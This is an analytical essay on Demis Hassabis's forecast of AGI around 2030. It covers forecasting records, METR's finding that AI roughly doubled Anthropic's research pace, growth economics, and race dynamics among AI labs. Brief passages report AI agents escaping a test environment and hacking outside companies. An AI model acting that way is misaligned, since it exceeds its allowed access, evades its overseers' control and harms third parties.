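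Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel, but he predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, rising to 97% in 2030. They had reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, and the companies passed $100 billion by July.

The largest known miss is in mathematics. According to Todd, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences gave a median date in December 2024 of about 2054 for AI solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. He reports that AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, followed in November. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

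Even experts who expected faster progress disagreed widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports that in 2025 a quarter of surveyed experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%.

AI company leaders have usually made the opposite mistake, expecting progress too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one success among the five predictions it had settled by September: a gold medal for AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Three of the four misses came from company leaders. Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Altman that agents would join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The fourth came from the scientist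 Geoffrey Hinton, who thought AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

The ledger is tiny and collects the "loudest" predictions, so its 20% success rate isn't a fair estimate of how accurate lab leaders are in general. It also counts a prediction that comes true six months late as a miss. Todd is more generous and finds that leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Things they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

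Todd's comparison covers 18 months in which AI progress sped up, so it favours anyone who was optimistic at the start. Hinton's mistake about radiologists shows that optimists can do badly in other periods. Most forecasters, including Todd, were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

### What a lab leader knows

Hassabis has information that outsiders lack, such as how unreleased models perform and which research ideas have failed. At Stanford, though, he made this advantage sound small. According to McDowell's transcript, he said that almost everyone could use what the frontier labs had after a delay of "just a few months". A lead of a few months helps a lot in predicting next year's models, but less in predicting 2030. Knowing the research plans is probably more useful, because some will take years.

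Lifland and his colleagues changed their forecasts in response to METR's findings, mainly because METR had seen evidence from inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their internal pace of development, and that people should have believed them months earlier. If he is right, outsiders have been too quick to dismiss what labs report about their current work. That is a reason to trust Hassabis when he says that agents have become useful or that technologies have arrived early, but a weaker reason to trust his date for AGI, because it is four years away and no internal document contains it.

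His own record is encouraging but hard to judge. He told Levin that when DeepMind took on protein folding, most people thought the field was at least 10 or 20 years from having enough data and the right algorithms. AlphaFold succeeded in about four. He showed excellent judgment about what AI could soon do, though he had picked the problem partly because it looked ready. But choosing to start a project is different from predicting a date, and people hear less about the projects that a successful founder misjudged. The best-known dated forecast, the founders' estimate that AGI would take 20 years from 2010, isn't due until 2030.

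### Money, belief and overconfidence

Hassabis himself told Levin that the public might be detecting "ulterior motives behind some of that messaging, raising money, other things", referring to the industry's public statements. He had just criticised some of his peers for being "way too certain".

He has less need to raise money than they do, because Google can pay for DeepMind out of the profits of its other businesses. But he still has commercial interests. His drug company, Isomorphic Labs, has raised money from outside investors, and Google has to persuade researchers to stay when rivals are hiring them away. He also made the remark about the foothills of the singularity at the end of a keynote that launched Google products.

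If he were mainly trying to create excitement, though, he could have named an earlier date. In January his forecast was later than those of many of his peers, and Amodei was already talking about software engineers being replaceable within a year. Kokotajlo and Lifland also now expect AGI sooner than he does, and money can't explain their forecasts because they don't run AI companies.

Amodei's behaviour is also hard to explain as hype alone. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in September he called for moderating the pace of AI development, after AI agents operated by several companies had intruded on other organisations' systems. A company that only wanted to sell more AI would have little reason to ask for this. An industry-wide slowdown might benefit a company that was already ahead, but Amodei would still have to take rapid progress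 seriously to want one for that reason.

Selection bias is a bigger problem than financial incentives, because it applies even when everyone is honest. Hassabis has wanted to build AGI since he was a teenager, and he told Levin he would have found a way to work on it even if DeepMind had failed. Few people who expected AGI in 2100 would have founded a company to build it in 2010. The heads of AI companies may well be right about when AGI will arrive, but asking only them leaves out most people who disagree.

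Selection also affects the other forecasts. People who think AI matters are more likely to read the AI Digest's newsletter, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many who are optimistic about their field. Selection makes agreement among lab leaders weak evidence, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Superforecasters, who have no such attachment to AI, did worse than the experts.

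His complaint about certainty applies to Hassabis more clearly than his complaint about money does. According to Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo's 80% range for the Automated Coder in August ran from January 2027 to April 2030, while Brendan Halstead's ended in 2050 and Lifland's in 2070. The three men work together and use the same model, yet their ranges end decades apart, even for a system that only has to replace programmers. Hassabis gave a range only two years wide for a system with all the abilities of the brain, and his "maybe" only partly makes up for that.

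One could adjust his date using the track record of other forecasts. If what leaders predict within six months takes six to 18, then the four years from the Stanford talk to mid-2030 become four to 12, which puts AGI between 2030 and 2038. This correction is probably too large, since the rule comes from short-range predictions, many of them by people bolder than Hassabis. The *AI 2027* scenario gives a smaller correction, because Lifland and colleagues found in August that events were moving at 70–90% of the speed it described. At that rate, mid-2030 becomes late 2030 to spring 2032.

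Neither correction allows for the acceleration that METR has since reported, which would make AGI arrive earlier. The year 2030 was a reasonable central guess in May, and it deserves more weight than the 2023 survey's estimate of 2047, because the survey's respondents had seen none of the progress made since. The one-year margin deserves very little weight. Someone relying on the forecast should allow for the possibility that AGI arrives in 2028 and the possibility that it still hasn't arrived by 2038.

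## The "new human era" and ten times the Industrial Revolution

Hassabis told Levin that AGI would be so transformative that it would in effect open "a new human era", which he calls the singularity. That word became famous with a narrower meaning, runaway growth in machine intelligence.

### The older singularity

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

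Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, called it the "singularity" in a 1993 essay because he thought nobody could predict anything beyond it. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Hassabis's central estimate is at the end of that range. Vinge expected the human era to end soon after such intelligence arrived, while Hassabis expects a new human era to start.

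In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers set out the reasoning in three premises:

1. Before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as people.
2. Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than any person.
3. Soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse.

He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon" to mean within decades, and he assumed that no war, ban or loss of interest would get in the way. The third premise is the hardest to defend because it requires each gain in intelligence to bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligence. If a machine can improve its successor by 10%, but that successor can improve the next by only 5%, and the gains keep halving, intelligence will keep rising but never get more than about 21% above its starting point.

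Hassabis's prediction of a new era requires only the first of these premises, though on a much shorter timescale. A system that matched the brain and never improved could still transform the world, because a company could run millions of copies. Hassabis must also assume that AGI will be cheap enough for people to use nearly everywhere, which Chalmers's argument did not require.

In his July essay, Hassabis wrote that "recursively self-improving systems" were on the horizon, meaning AI that improves AI so that each gain speeds the next. It is hard to see how a century of change could fit into a decade without something like this. Self-improvement could also make AGI arrive sooner, so the evidence for it affects both his forecast date and what he expects to follow.

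### Faster progress at Anthropic

Observers agree that AI now helps AI researchers but disagree about what this means. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports that some see it as a step towards fully automated research and others as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

METR's finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled the pace at which it improves its models comes from the closest look any outsider has had. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times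 as fast as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The result also depends heavily on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, with Mythos, and no other change of pace.

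AI's share of the speed-up is harder to determine. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, but thinks other factors helped in late 2025. It guesses that AI's current share is about 80%, based mainly on evidence the public can't see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. METR measured people working with AI, which is still some way from Good's machine.

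The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale training in step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic's models sped up similarly in late 2025. Nobody credited AI agents with the earlier change, because agents weren't good enough then, so Anthropic may just have gotten the same benefit from reasoning training a year later. This is a good objection, and it fits the lower figure for all developers. It can't fully explain Anthropic's speedup if METR has read the redacted evidence correctly, but nobody outside can check that.

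Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling of progress would imply if AI caused it. Suppose better algorithms and more computing power each account for half of normal progress. To double the total without extra computing power, the contribution from algorithms must rise from one half to three halves, so they must improve three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If experiments and labour matter equally, tripling output through labour alone takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, estimates four to nine times the labour. She then raises this to about ten times because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

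Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times, which is close. But people are poor judges of this. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Models are far better now, but people may still be misjudging how much they help.

Anthropic has been slow to describe how much AI is speeding up its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts the company's public statement in August that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2" with the figure of 1.97 that METR calculated from the private version of the same report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had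 met its threshold for dramatic acceleration, based on what it expected from future models.

### OpenAI's loss record

The other evidence comes from OpenAI, which published a record of how well its models predict text before any further training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester shows the model the first three words and looks up the probability it gave to the fourth. The tester takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability and averages the results over a long text:

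log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

A token is a word or part of a word, and N is the number of tokens. Lower scores are better. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token. The increase matters more than its size suggests because the easy tokens were already easy for the earliest model, so further gains come from tokens that take some understanding to predict.

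*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) plots the scores of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The score fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at scores between 0.68 and 0.70. A lab at 0.76 would reach that range in five or six months at the new rate, compared with around three years at the old one.

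OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, considers this measure the key to understanding progress in AI, but it misses a lot. It ignores reinforcement learning, the second stage of training (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3, for example, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). By this measure, OpenAI made almost no progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the newer model was much better.

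The record may also exaggerate the progress of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) mentions in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the code sample was small, that OpenAI had changed how it divides text into tokens, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artifact. Broader capability indices show no matching break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively attributes the gap to differences in how well models use extra output.

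AI may not be the main cause either. *gw's Shortform* (2026) notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, and that the model it produced around March, code-named Spud, then combined two years of research. On this account, people did the work, and the results arrived late and all at once. AI has probably done some of this work since. Huxiu's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March, and that its coding agent contributed to insights about pretraining.

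Next year's data should help settle this. If gw is right, OpenAI's loss will fall slowly again once the backlog runs out. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's line will stay straight at its new, steeper slope. Recursive self-improvement requires the lines to keep getting steeper, and a year of data from each lab isn't enough to distinguish that from a single change in slope.

### What ten times the Industrial Revolution would mean

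Hassabis makes his largest claim about the economy, which none of this measures. At Stanford he multiplied ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution by ten times the speed to get "a hundred X". In his July essay the figure was "perhaps 10x". He did not say what he was measuring. Income per person is the obvious measure, and using it, the claim can be read in at least three ways.

Growth of 1% a year for a century multiplies income by 2.7. Income would have to grow by about 10.5% a year to increase as much in a decade. This calculation covers only the "ten times faster" half of the claim.

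One way to interpret "ten times the impact" is to multiply the income gain by ten. A 2.7-fold rise in income is a gain of 170%, and ten times that is 1,700%, which would leave people with 18 times their original income. Reaching that in a decade would take growth of about 34% a year.

Because growth compounds, economists usually compare logarithms instead. Ten times the logarithmic growth means multiplying income by 2.7 ten times over, or about 21,000-fold, which takes ten years of growth at 170% a year. This is the only reading that makes "a hundred X" literally correct, because the annual logarithmic growth rate is a hundred times the original 1%. Hassabis is very unlikely to have meant this, since it would turn a salary of $50,000 into one of about a billion dollars.

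Estimates by the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley imply that Britain's income per person grew by only 0.3–0.5% a year, roughly, for most of the Industrial Revolution, from 1760 to 1830. Growth reached about 1% only after that. On those figures, income per person rose by about 80% in the century from 1760, and matching that rise in a decade would take growth of about 6% a year.

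China's income per person grew by about 10% a year in the 2000s, so the weakest reading has a precedent. But China could import machines and methods that richer countries had already developed. Economies at the technological frontier have to develop new ones, and none has ever grown nearly that fast for a decade.

The United States shows no sign of it yet. The government's revised estimate of 25 November showed that the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, helped by investment in AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, and a decade of growth at that rate would raise it by only 23%. But British figures from the 1770s wouldn't have looked like an industrial revolution either.

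Income also leaves out much of what Hassabis cares about. DeepMind gives AlphaFold's predictions away, so they barely show up in GDP. A cure for a common cancer could matter enormously but add little to output. If he meant this kind of impact, his "ten times" is closer to a figure of speech, and no statistic could confirm or refute it.

### Why growth might explode

Economists have a standard equation for output:

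Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, A is the level of technology, and α is about one-third. Doubling capital without adding workers raises output by only 26%, because there aren't enough people to run the extra machines. That is why investment alone can't keep an economy growing.

Now suppose machines can do every job. Labour becomes something a company can build more of, and the equation turns into Y = A × K. Doubling the machines doubles output, which pays for still more machines. If s is the share of output that people invest and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year, capital grows at the rate

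growth = s × A − δ

Better technology used to make people richer, but here it also makes the economy grow faster. If machines also do the research, growth keeps accelerating even when new ideas get harder to find, because the number of researchers rises with output. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones analysed models of this kind in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In the most extreme versions, output becomes infinite by a certain date, which is a mathematical singularity, though the real economy would hit some physical limit first.

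By the same equation, an economy that invests a quarter of its output and loses 5% of its capital a year can grow 34% a year only if its capital produces its own value in goods every eight months. Today this takes around three years. Software can be copied far faster than that, but so far factories, power stations and robots can't.

Others who argue that AI could bring rapid growth are often more cautious than Hassabis. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu considered nine objections to the idea that AI could make the world economy grow about ten times faster. They found most of the objections weak, but concluded only that such growth was plausible and that high confidence in it was unwarranted. Dario Amodei has suggested that growth of 10–20% a year might be possible. Those rates would satisfy only the weakest reading of Hassabis's claim and are well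 below 34%.

### The slowest task

The opposing models start from the fact that most production needs many different things at once. A house needs a design, permission, bricks and a plumber, so free designs don't make houses free. Suppose each task i accounts for a share sᵢ of the economy, its output rises by a factor xᵢ, and people can only partly substitute one task for another. With an elasticity of substitution of one-half, a common assumption in this literature, total output rises by the factor

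1 / (s₁/x₁ + s₂/x₂ + …)

If AI raises productivity in some tasks so much that they become effectively free, and everything else stays the same, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s), where s is those tasks' share of the economy. Making tasks worth half the economy free would therefore only double output.

| Reading of the claim | Income after ten years | Growth a year | Time for equipment to produce its own value | Share of the economy AI must make free |
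|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same change in a decade | 2.7 times | 10.5% | 19 months | 63% |
| Ten times the gain | 18 times | 34% | 8 months | 94% |
| Ten times the logarithmic growth | 21,000 times | 170% | 7 weeks | 99.995% |

Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that American jobs that can be done entirely from home earn 46% of all wages. Wages are roughly 60% of the economy, so these jobs account for about 28% of it. If an AI on a computer did all of this work at no cost, the formula gives a one-off gain in output of about 40%. If every other job were also done at no cost, output would be multiplied by 2.5, which is still slightly below the weakest reading of Hassabis's claim. To go further, AI would have to add capital or invent better technology, as it does in the models of explosive growth. His claim therefore depends heavily on robots and on research outside the computer,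 where he expects progress to be slower.

Anthropic provides a small test of the bottleneck argument. METR's *Notes* mention the company's report that its staff merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, reasons that if researchers had spent half their time on other work, and needed code and that work in fixed proportions, they could at most have doubled their useful code. An eightfold rise suggests that they have found ways around the bottleneck, and Kwa argues that each researcher is probably more than twice as productive. But much of the extra code may have little value, since a team can test more ideas without finding good ones any more often.

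The best-known low estimate is by Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect by the average cost saving on them. He estimated that AI could help with about 20% of tasks and that companies would find it profitable in about 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. With an average saving of about 14%, productivity would rise by 0.66% over the decade. He cut this to 0.53% because the tasks AI takes on later would be harder.

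Acemoglu's inputs came from studies of early chatbots, which could not do a day's work on their own, so those inputs are probably too low for the AI of 2026. His formula is also accurate only for small changes, and he wasn't trying to forecast an economy with AGI. He and Hassabis disagree more about what the technology will be able to do than about economics.

### The quarrel with economists

Hassabis told the students that he was "a little bit astounded" by economists, who ask him where AI is showing up in GDP. He answered that AI is ten times the Industrial Revolution and that economists should start planning for it, which assumes the economic impact they doubt.

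American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for a century and a half, and even electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers did not permanently raise that rate. In his July essay, Hassabis compares AGI with electricity, but electricity was slow to raise productivity. The economic historian Paul David showed in 1990 that American factories had electric motors before 1900, but productivity took off only in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their buildings around the motors.

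Interest rates are another reason for doubt. People who expect to be 18 times richer in ten years have little reason to save, so lenders should demand very high returns. In standard models, expected growth of 10% a year pushes interest rates, after inflation, to around 10% or more. The US government borrows at far lower rates. Investors have misjudged technology before, but they would make a lot of money by predicting this correctly.

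Hassabis has an answer, though he didn't give it at Stanford. Cars and computers still needed people to run them, and AGI by his definition might not. In that case, the record of the past 150 years is a poor guide to AGI's effects, because no machine has ever been able to replace labour in general. The GDP figures are good evidence that the transformation hasn't begun, but they don't help much in predicting whether it will. If AGI came with capable robots, growth near 10% a year would be quite possible. Growth of 34% would also require people to build mines, power lines and factories at a speed no country has approached, and there is almost no support for that part of the claim.

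### What would stay scarce

Hassabis expects a "post-scarcity" world, in which resources no longer limit what people can do. A year before the Stanford talk, he predicted "an era of radical abundance", according to Fortune (2025). In McDowell's transcript, he argues that such a world would need a new economic system, probably one that hasn't been tried, because people designed all the earlier ones for a zero-sum world of limited resources. He expects this world to include travel to the stars and the use of resources from across the solar system within 10 to 30 years, if the technology goes well.

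The argument confuses scarcity with zero-sum competition. A farmer and a shoemaker both gain when they trade, even though land and leather are limited. The Industrial Revolution made most people richer without making anything unlimited, so AGI wouldn't create the first non-zero-sum world.

Levin brought up a useful precedent, an essay John Maynard Keynes wrote during the Depression about the economic lives of his generation's grandchildren. In 1930, Keynes predicted that by 2030 living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher and people would need to work only 15 hours a week. He was right about income, but most people still work more than twice those hours, partly because they want things their grandparents never had.

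Keynes saw the difficulty himself. He distinguished needs that people feel regardless of what others have from the wish to be ahead of others, which may have no limit. Growth can't satisfy that wish for everybody. Only one family can own a particular house above the beach, and a university that admitted everyone would no longer be selective. Human attention is also limited, however many films and songs AI can make. Things that stay scarce tend to rise in price as everything else gets cheaper.

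Energy use puts a physical limit on growth on Earth. People now use energy at an average rate of about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use rose along with output at 34% a year, it would match that sunlight in about 30 years, and the waste heat would make the planet uninhabitable long before then. To avoid this, the economy would have to use far less energy per unit of output, move its growth into space, or grow more slowly. The solar system therefore matters to Hassabis's forecast, because abundance on the scale he describes would not fit on Earth.

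Post-scarcity is a weak reason to replace the present economic system, because a society with scarce land and energy still has to decide who gets them, and prices are a fairly good way to do it. A better reason is that most people now get their income from work. If machines did nearly all the work, wages would no longer give people a share of what the economy produced. The owners of the machines would receive most of the income unless governments or the owners themselves arranged otherwise.

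### Who would get the gains

The Industrial Revolution offers little reassurance. The economic historian Robert Allen calculated that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Workers eventually shared in the gains. A change ten times faster might shrink those 60 years to six, but it would leave people much less time to retrain, organise or change the law.

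If growth were as fast as Hassabis expects, a government could easily afford to share the gains. Suppose it took 10% of output and divided it equally. If average income rose to 18 times today's level, everyone would receive 1.8 times today's average income without working. If it rose to only 2.7 times today's level, they would receive about a quarter of today's average, which few people would want to live on. Sharing would be hardest under slower growth, which economists find more believable.

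Sharing the gains is even harder between countries, because the companies that might owe the tax are mostly in the United States and China. A student asked Hassabis how Africa and other poor regions would benefit. He pointed to AlphaFold, which three million researchers in 190 countries have used, and which has given scientists working on neglected diseases a head start. He also hopes that Isomorphic Labs can cut the cost of developing a drug from billions of dollars to tens of millions or less. The company could then earn its profits in rich countries and develop cures for poor ones without needing a return.

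This could work for knowledge, which costs almost nothing to copy. But it wouldn't give anyone a share in a mine or a data centre, and it depends on the company's goodwill. Hassabis told the students it would be wrong for only a few people, companies or nations to benefit. He asked, "but how's that going to be done?" and said answers were needed now. In his July essay, seven weeks later, he was still asking what new economic models would help everyone thrive.

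## His argument that competition makes regulation necessary

Hassabis wants everyone to benefit from AGI, but he thinks companies are developing it in the wrong environment. At Stanford, Levin recalled that Hassabis had long wanted the frontier labs to regulate themselves, for example by holding back technology that might be dangerous. He asked whether that was still realistic now that they were in "breakneck competition". Hassabis's reply amounts to an argument in five steps:

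1. AGI could do great harm as well as great good.
2. Making an AI system safer takes time.
3. A lab that spends less time on safety gains an advantage over its rivals.
4. Labs therefore cut back on safety, even though all of them want it.
5. They can't stop this by themselves, so governments have to step in somehow.

Two parts of his argument need more support than he gave. A lab will cut back on safety only if the advantage matters more to it than the added danger, and a catastrophe would hurt the lab too. The labs need government regulation only if they can't make and keep an agreement of their own.

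### The double race

In McDowell's transcript, Hassabis described "a double race". The companies are racing each other, which he called "pretty life or death for them", and the United States is racing China. He said he had worried about this for 10 or 15 years, as more technology leaders realised how important AI would be.

The race with China makes the race between companies harder to stop. The US government could slow all American labs equally, so that none lost ground to another, but they would all lose ground to Chinese labs. In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for "pacing" AI, which means slowing the growth of its abilities so that safety work can keep up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei conceded that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China. The Chinese response was discouraging, judging by the phrase "Cold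 War tactic", quoted in TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

According to The Stanford Daily, Hassabis argued for more international coordination within the next five to ten years, which means by 2031 to 2036. He expects AGI between 2029 and 2031, so if the newspaper paraphrased him correctly, the coordination meant to govern AGI could come after it.

### The prisoner's dilemma

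Hassabis said that the labs were in a prisoners' dilemma, in which "a defector has some advantage". The name comes from a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but both would serve less time if neither informed than if both did.

The same thing can happen to two labs that each choose between being careful and rushing. In this table, the first number in each cell is Lab A's payoff and the second is Lab B's. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters.

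| | Lab B is careful | Lab B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Lab A rushes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Lab B is careful, Lab A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by being careful. If Lab B rushes, Lab A gets 2 by rushing and 1 by being careful. Each lab therefore does better by rushing, whatever the other does. They end up with 2 each when they could have had 3 each by being careful. A promise to be careful doesn't help, because each lab would gain by breaking it.

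### Adding a catastrophe

This table leaves out the reason for being careful. Hassabis said, "Nobody wants something catastrophic to go wrong," and if he is right, the labs may not be in a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose each lab that rushes has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe that leaves both labs with nothing. The average payoff for rushing alone falls from 4 to 2.8, and the careful lab's falls from 1 to 0.7. If both rush, they avoid catastrophe 49% of the time, so each gets 0.98 on average.

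| | Lab B is careful | Lab B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0.7, 2.8 |
| **Lab A rushes** | 2.8, 0.7 | 0.98, 0.98 |

A lab that expects its rival to be careful now does best by being careful too, since 3 is more than 2.8, so mutual care is stable. But a lab that expects its rival to rush should still rush, since 0.98 is more than 0.7. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though either can catch a hare alone.

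Each lab's best choice now depends on how much it trusts its rival to be careful. With these payoffs, a lab should be careful if it is at least 58% sure that its rival will be. If the risk from each rushing lab rises to 40%, it only needs to be 17% sure. If that risk is above 50%, being careful is best whatever the rival does, and if it is below 25%, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again.

These percentages depend on the invented payoffs. If rushing alone were worth only 5% more than mutual care, a risk of about 5% would be enough to make mutual care stable. Stability depends on how the danger to the lab compares with what it could gain by rushing.

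### Which game the labs are playing

The best-known formal model of an AI race suggests that fear of a shared catastrophe may not be enough to stop teams from giving up safety for speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes n teams, each with some level of skill, that choose how much safety to give up to go faster. The first team to finish wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works properly. If the AI doesn't work properly, there is a disaster and every team gets a payoff of zero.

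If no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself, each chooses the safety level

s = μ / (e × n)

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. Here μ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks, and e measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 if it doesn't care who wins to 1 if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of one-half, so disaster strikes half the time. With five teams, the risk rises to 80%.

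The teams take such risks because they can give up safety a little at a time, which a table with only two choices doesn't show. If two teams are completely safe and one cuts its safety by a percentage point, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 51%. The extra risk of disaster matters only if that team wins, which happens about half the time, so the team gains about twice as much as it loses. Its rival has the same reason to make a cut, and then both have a reason to make another.

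But these teams choose once and can't react to each other, whereas real labs can. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety research. They find that both firms race if the risk is low, and that pacing is stable if it is high. In between, either outcome is stable, as in a stag hunt. The boundaries are at disaster rates of

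(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

where α is how fast a firm's profit grows with its own capability, β is how fast it shrinks with its rival's, and g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is one-half, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If g rises to 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so faster safety research makes cooperation possible at much lower levels of risk.

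In one of their examples from the middle range, a firm that slows down temporarily while its rival never does earns only 1.5% less than it would by racing. That difference is enough to keep both firms racing, though both would do better if they slowed down together.

The two models have opposite implications for openness. In the older one, the risk with two teams rises from 50% to 67% when each team knows the other's skill, because a team with a close rival cuts more corners. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is easier to sustain when firms can quickly see what their rivals have built, since a firm that cheats in secret can build a lead before anyone responds. Their assumption is closer to how labs work, but competition also makes labs secretive. When METR examined Anthropic's research, the company said it made redactions to remove information that could speed up other developers.

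Labs have shown some signs of cooperation. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed that labs adopt common limits on capability and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's record of pretraining loss. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its training in July after its agents escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies.

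The pause is better evidence than anything the labs' leaders have said. Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September, but every lab would want the others to slow down even in a prisoner's dilemma.

The prisoner's dilemma probably fits ordinary product releases, where another month of testing loses customers and a catastrophe is very unlikely. The stag hunt fits better when labs decide whether to let AI take over AI research, provided their leaders believe what they say about the danger. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI models, similarly pairs races for capability with the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt.

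Labs also disagree about the danger. In the example above, a lab that puts the risk at 5% expects a payoff of 3.8 from rushing alone, so it will rush even if its rival puts the risk at 40%. The rival then has no reason to trust it, and the least worried lab determines how fast the others move. A lab that is losing may also care less about the risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports as its main finding that being behind in the race led to unsafe development.

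So Hassabis may have named the wrong game for the most dangerous decisions, but his conclusion that competition makes regulation necessary holds. Labs in a stag hunt still need someone to check that their rivals are being careful, and to restrain any lab that isn't worried.

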